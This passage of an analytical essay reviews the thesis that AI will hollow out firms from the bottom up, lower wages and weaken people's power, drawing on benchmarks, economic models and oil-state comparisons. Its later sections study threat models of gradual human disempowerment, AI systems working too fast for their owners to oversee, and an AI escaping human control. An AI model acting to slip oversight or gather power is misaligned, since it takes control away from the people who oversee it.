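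The sample isn't an ideal match for the thesis either. The median firm had 38 employees, while Drago had in mind firms with more than 500. Firms with at least 100 employees were the most likely to expect cuts, and 43% of those in the information economy expected to hire fewer beginners. "Experienced" meant having in-depth knowledge of a field, so the category includes specialists who manage nobody and provides little evidence about whether firms will remove layers of management.

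Among firms whose revenue had fallen and which expected it to fall again, 41% thought AI would reduce their hiring of experienced staff, compared with 22.6% of firms whose revenue was neither steadily rising nor steadily falling. This fits stage 3, in which some firms wait for a bad quarter to make their cuts, but managers of struggling firms may also be blaming AI for cuts they would have made anyway. Rost and Stephany did not plan this comparison in advance, and it cannot separate the two explanations.

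Layoff announcements have the same weakness. They give companies' own explanations for job cuts, and investors may prefer to hear about AI than about falling sales. Hosseini and Lichtinger used a better test, comparing firms that adopted AI with similar firms that did not, and found no drop in senior employment. American payroll records also show little sign of a drop among experienced workers. Managers expect a wider effect than these studies have measured, although the studies use seniority and age, which only roughly indicate who manages other people.

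### How far up AI can work now

AI's ability to finish paid work has risen very quickly. The Remote Labor Index, a test by the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, gives AI agents 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video animation and data analysis. Human evaluators compare each result with a paid professional's work. The score is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

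*Remote Labor Index* introduced the test in October 2025, when the best agent scored 2.5%. About eight months later the top score was 16%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Two other leading models in the same comparison, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored about 21%.

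The median project took a professional about 11.5 hours, according to Scale AI. An agent that completes these projects is doing skilled work that lasts longer than a day, which is some of what the thesis expects in stage 4. But a freelance project comes with a clear brief, and someone else has already decided that it is worth doing. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, argue that even high scores would not show that AI can automate a whole profession, because the tasks are well-defined and fairly self-contained. Much of a manager's job is to write the brief, choose between projects and deal with the consequences months later. AI could therefore replace a veteran specialist who works on self-contained projects before it replaces a junior manager.

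AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code by October 2026, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer the work or contribute to it, according to Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). This looks more like the start of stage 3, when people increasingly manage AI systems, than stage 5, when AI works better without managers.

The 88% does not mean that 88% of the engineers are safe, since a person who only has to steer can handle many more changes than one who writes all the code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers now release eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. More code is not the same as more useful software, but the figure shows how a firm can still need engineers while needing fewer of them for a given amount of code. Whether it employs fewer depends on how much more software it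 wants.

The speed of any climb also depends on how fast AI improves, because each stage of the thesis begins with better systems. In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant acceleration in its AI progress. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that by late November the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was describing the use of AI to build its successors as a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. If using AI this way speeds up progress, firms that have stopped training juniors will have a shorter wait for AI that can do senior work, and Drago's reply to the training objection becomes more plausible.

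### Companies without people

In stage 5, a few executives direct a very large number of agents. Part of the technology for this exists. Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.2 can work on loosely defined engineering problems for days and coordinate hundreds of other agents, sometimes more than a thousand. This coordination takes over some of what middle managers do, such as dividing up work and checking results. It does not decide which products a company should make or whom it should trust, and it does not replace managers of human staff.

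AI's ability to handle routine administration is less certain than the engineering results might suggest. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest score in Anthropic's comparison on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, at 53.9%. A company without employees would need its agents to do such work reliably, since no person would be there to notice a missed payment or a contract with the wrong terms.

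Stage 6 requires still more of AI, because the board must trust it with decisions whose results may take years to appear. Freelance projects and code changes don't test this. An agent can complete its assignments well and still run a company badly if it has to choose the work itself and chooses wrongly. The board would also have few past cases by which to judge an AI, whereas it can review a human candidate's record at other firms.

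The law may stop some companies from going that far. The legal barriers that Drago expected apply to companies owned by AI agents, but stage 6 does not require AI to own anything. Human shareholders could keep the company and a human board could oversee it while AI did all the work below. The laws that matter for such a firm are those governing how much its directors may delegate to software and who is liable when the software causes harm. Drago did not discuss these, but he doubted that the law would hold back a better-performing kind of firm indefinitely, since the market often finds a way around legal barriers.

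## From emptied companies to people's loss of power

Drago and Laine argue that pyramid replacement leads to the intelligence curse. If firms stop needing workers, wages will fall across the economy and governments will collect less revenue from workers. Governments and companies will then lose their reason to invest in people.

Any of these steps might not happen even if the earlier ones do. For instance, people who lose office jobs might find other work. Drago and Laine think some may move into manual jobs, until robots take over those as well.

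### How wages could collapse

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) model how wages change as machines take over more of the economy's tasks. They rank tasks by how much computing a machine needs to perform them. Machines can do every task below a threshold that rises over time, and only people can do the tasks above it.

At first, automation raises wages. Machines make the automated tasks plentiful, and the economy needs the other tasks to go with them, so human work becomes more valuable. But as fewer human tasks remain, workers crowd into them. Let Φ be the share of tasks that machines can do, K the amount of capital (machines, computers and buildings) and L the amount of labor, in units that are equally productive on an automated task. Labor stops being scarce when

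Φ ≥ K / (K + L)

Beyond this point, some people have to do work that machines can also do, and a worker earns no more than the capital that could do the same job. With ten units of capital for each unit of labor, this point comes when machines can do 10/11, or about 91%, of tasks. In Korinek and Suh's illustration of this case, wages climb until machines can do slightly more than 80% of tasks and then drop by about 85%, so rising wages are not evidence against a coming collapse.

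Investment works in the other direction, because more capital raises the threshold. The outcome depends on whether automation or investment moves faster, as four simulations show:

| Scenario | Assumption | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, and some always remain | Keep rising |
| Baseline AGI | Machines can do everything within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
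| Aggressive AGI | Machines can do everything within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Burst of automation | Machines take over many tasks quickly, but a long tail remains | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

Drago and Laine overstate this model's result when they cite it as showing that wages plummet "by default". Wages keep rising in its business-as-usual scenario, and the model cannot be used to determine which scenario is realistic. Society could also keep wages from plummeting by reserving enough jobs for people, such as those of priests and judges. But a fixed supply of an essential input such as minerals would eventually bring wages down even under business as usual.

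The model also doesn't show whether people would be poor, because its single household supplies all the labor and owns all the capital. That household grows richer even as its wages collapse. In a real economy, who became poor would depend on who owned the capital.

The other main source for the wage argument is Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, which describes three mechanisms. One is a shortage of physical capital. In a standard model, where A is the level of technology and a and b measure how much labor and capital contribute to output, the wage is

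wage = a × A × L^(a−1) × K^b

AI that can replace any worker adds to the labor supply, L. Suppose a is 0.6 and b is 0.4. If L grows tenfold and nothing else changes, wages fall by 60%, but if capital also grows tenfold, wages stay the same. This mechanism therefore works only if companies can add AI workers much faster than anyone can build factories and railways, and if better technology doesn't make up the difference.

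Limited land and energy could hold wages down even if capital grows as fast as labor. Suppose labor still accounts for 0.6 of output, capital for 0.3 and land for the remaining 0.1. A tenfold increase in both labor and capital would then lower wages by about 21%, because the amount of land stays the same. Technological progress has more than offset this effect since the Industrial Revolution, and Barnett thinks it could do so for many years after AGI. He expects progress to slow eventually because of physical limits. Even 1% growth a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129.

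The remaining mechanism removes the floor under wages. When people are the only workers, wages cannot stay below the cost of survival for long, because workers would die and labor would become scarce again. AI workers don't need food, so if running one eventually costs less than feeding a person, wages can fall below what a person needs to live. Losing the wage floor matters only if something else is already pushing wages down.

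Barnett guessed that wages had a 1 in 3 chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) describes a less drastic limit. Once computers can do all economically valuable work, wages approach the value of what the computing power needed to replace a worker could otherwise produce. That could still be a decent wage if computing power has other valuable uses.

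### What governments would live on

Korinek points out in a talk, *The Economics of Transformative AI*, that the tax system is designed on the assumption that people earn money by working. Drago and Laine expect that if people no longer do, governments will get most of their revenue from taxes on AI companies and the companies that use AI. Corporate taxes made up 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022. Norway gets about 30% of its state revenue from oil, the Democratic Republic of the Congo about a third from mining, and Saudi Arabia 75% from oil. Drago and Laine propose treating it as a warning sign if other countries' revenue starts to look like that of these three.

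A rising corporate share of tax revenue could easily mislead, because a profit boom can raise it even if nobody loses a job. American companies' pre-tax earnings grew by $1.2 trillion, or 30%, in a year, according to Hindustan Times' *How the AI boom could worsen the rich world's fiscal crunch* (2026). The article also warns that tax revenue may be harder to raise even if growth is higher. A government that lost revenue from workers and failed to tax AI profits would be short of money and have a strong reason to keep people in taxable jobs. A fall in the share of revenue from wages would be a more direct sign, provided that total revenue held up.

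### The comparison with oil states

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine argue that governments and companies look after people because people bring in money and can threaten those in power by voting or revolting. A government that taxes wages gains from good schools and fair courts because they make its citizens more productive. A technology company offers engineers high salaries and free meals because it needs their skills.

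Governments that depend on revenue from oil or minerals, known as rentier states, gain less from investing in their people. Countries rich in natural resources tend to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with more varied economies, a pattern called the resource curse.

Not all resource-rich autocracies treat their people badly. Drago and Laine borrow a comparison from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both had resource income of just over $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014, and each was ruled by a single autocrat from the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, and most people remained in extreme poverty.

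The two countries had similar resource income, so that income can't explain the difference. Eibl and Hertog argue that autocrats build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt, as in Oman. Drago and Laine reply that AI would weaken such threats, because a government with AI surveillance and autonomous drones could detect and defeat almost any uprising. For autocracies, then, the prediction depends at least as much on how much AI strengthens the police and army as on where the taxes come from.

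Norway avoided the curse through good government. It was already a stable democracy with a capable civil service when it discovered oil, and its oil fund is worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person. Masi and Ricciuti found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those with fairly strong democracies escaped the harm.

If AI works like oil, this is encouraging for established democracies. Drago and Laine think AI will be worse. Oil runs out, which gives governments a reason to develop other industries, and an oil state still needs people to staff its army and bureaucracy. AI keeps improving and could replace those people too. Norway is only a partial test of how a democracy fares when its government doesn't need its citizens, because about 70% of Norway's state revenue comes from sources other than oil and its government has always needed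 them.

Critics also question whether such comparisons show what causes the resource curse, since Norway and the Congo differ in far more than their institutions. The authors reply by citing research on how a government's sources of revenue shape it, particularly the work of political scientist Terry Lynn Karl. But Karl made an exception for countries that had built capable states before they came to depend on a resource. That exception would probably cover most rich democracies.

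### A wider version of the argument

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), published three months before Drago and Laine's series. They argue that people could lose influence over society step by step, without any AI system trying to seize power.

Kulveit and colleagues ask why economies, governments and cultures have served people as well as they have. They note that people have some control through deliberate choices, such as how they vote and what they buy, but suspect it matters more that these systems have needed people to function. Even a dictator needs police and soldiers who will follow orders. This protection is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

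People's spending guides what companies produce, and they can spend mainly because they earn wages. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, and labor's share of GDP has stayed near 60% for more than a century. If AI did the work, people might remain well off through dividends or state payments but control a shrinking part of the economy. In the worst case, AI operations would outbid them for land and energy, and they could no longer afford necessities.

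Culture has depended on people too. An ideology that destroyed the communities holding it tended to disappear with them. If AI systems produce and spread ideas among themselves, harmful ones could survive without human followers. Governments would also need fewer taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so they would have less to fear from people who refused to cooperate.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that even a healthy government's attempts to protect people from an economy that no longer needs them could backfire. If a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people depend on a government that no longer depends on them. Companies that profit from AI can also spend their money on lobbying and on shaping public opinion, which helps them grow richer. Losing influence in one area therefore makes it harder for people to resist losing it in the others.

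Pyramid replacement adds detail to the economic part of this argument by describing how competition could remove people from a firm rank by rank. *Gradual Disempowerment* mentions the same competition and, like Drago in his reply to the training objection, predicts that firms will stop developing skills they expect AI to replace. But its conclusion doesn't depend on juniors losing their jobs first. People could lose influence through culture or government while many still had jobs. Drago and Laine say little about this possibility.

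The two works also differ on who would end up in control. Drago and Laine worry mostly that it would be the few people and organizations that own AI, whereas Kulveit and colleagues think even those owners could lose control to AI systems that work too fast for anyone to oversee.

Drago and Laine make largely the same argument in *What Happens When AI Replaces Workers?* (2025), where they call work most people's main bargaining chip but emphasize ownership more than before. They hope people will own AI systems and direct them as a board directs a company.

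### Could redistribution or resistance break the chain?

Barnett now stresses a more hopeful outcome. In *Life after work*, he, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) still expect full automation to make wages collapse, but think most people would be far richer because of their assets and government benefits. Social spending in developed countries has grown from less than 10% of GDP in the early 20th century to between 15% and 35%. They calculate that if American output and tax revenue grew tenfold, the government could lower the retirement age to 18 and pay each adult more than $150,000 a year. They have an interest in this view because their company, Mechanize, is working to automate labor.

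They compare this future to Qatar, where migrants make up about 94% of the workforce but only citizens can claim most welfare benefits, including minimum pensions worth over $5,700 a month. The example shows that people can live well from work that others do, and that doing the work doesn't guarantee a share of the wealth. The second point weakens Drago and Laine's claim that work is the main source of bargaining power. But citizens' comfort lasts only as long as the state keeps paying. The long rise in social spending doesn't show whether a state would keep paying citizens whose labor and taxes it no longer needed, because spending rose while governments still needed both.

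Drago and Laine doubt that governments would fund a generous basic income, since a country that taxed its AI companies heavily could fall behind its rivals. They also argue that people without power should not trust any arrangement to last, however rich the economy becomes.

People may resist before they lose power. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticizes *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al.) for modelling only the forces that make the problem worse and leaving out political conflict and organized opposition. This is a little unfair, because *Gradual Disempowerment* does discuss attempts to regulate AI and how these could backfire. But it shows only that resistance could fail, not how likely failure is.

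Other critics think economic pressure is too slow to matter compared with an AI-assisted coup or an AI system that escapes human control. Drago and Laine accept that either could come first. They expect more gradual AI progress with several competing developers, and argue that coups become easier once those in power no longer need ordinary people.

*The Intelligence Curse* also uses history to argue that incentives shape societies in the long run. It describes how scarce bronze weapons let a small chariot-riding elite dominate the battlefield, until iron made it possible to arm large infantry armies and power spread more widely. Such changes are good evidence that technology can shift power, but they took generations, so they don't show that power would shift before people had time to react.

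### The proposed remedies

*The Intelligence Curse* proposes averting catastrophes, spreading AI widely and strengthening democracy. It opposes putting AI development under a single national project or global authority, because whoever ran it would also control the economy's main source of income. Instead, it proposes reducing the risk of catastrophe with defensive technology, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, monitoring wastewater for new diseases and rewriting insecure software. Because a catastrophe would give governments a reason to centralize control, the paper also presents preventing one as a defense against the intelligence curse.

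*The Intelligence Curse* proposes that developers build AI that assists workers, so that people stay economically useful. People and small firms could adapt models to their own knowledge and run them on their own hardware. Later, each person might have agents that earn income on their behalf. The government would tax that income, so it would still have a reason to care how well the person was doing.

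Drago and Laine admit that using AI to assist workers is not a permanent solution. It may not protect juniors in the short term either, because in Friebel and colleagues' model a firm can nearly stop hiring them even when AI only makes its existing staff more productive.

To protect democracy, they recommend campaign finance reform, stronger anti-corruption laws, faster courts and legislatures, and preparations to share AI's profits, perhaps through a public wealth fund. The economist Roger Myerson shares part of their concern. In *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he warns that AI could concentrate power and undermine political institutions unless societies reinforce their local foundations.

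Drago and Laine would also ban AI from owning assets or serving as a company executive or director. The ban would block the final stage of pyramid replacement, in which a firm has no human employees, but a company could still reduce its staff to a few executives.

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking how much influence people retain, requiring human oversight of important decisions and taxing AI revenue. They expect limits on AI to be mostly temporary, because countries that adopt them give up some growth and could fall behind those that don't. Such limits would therefore need international coordination. An agreement strong enough to restrain every major country might require the kind of central authority that Drago and Laine want to avoid.
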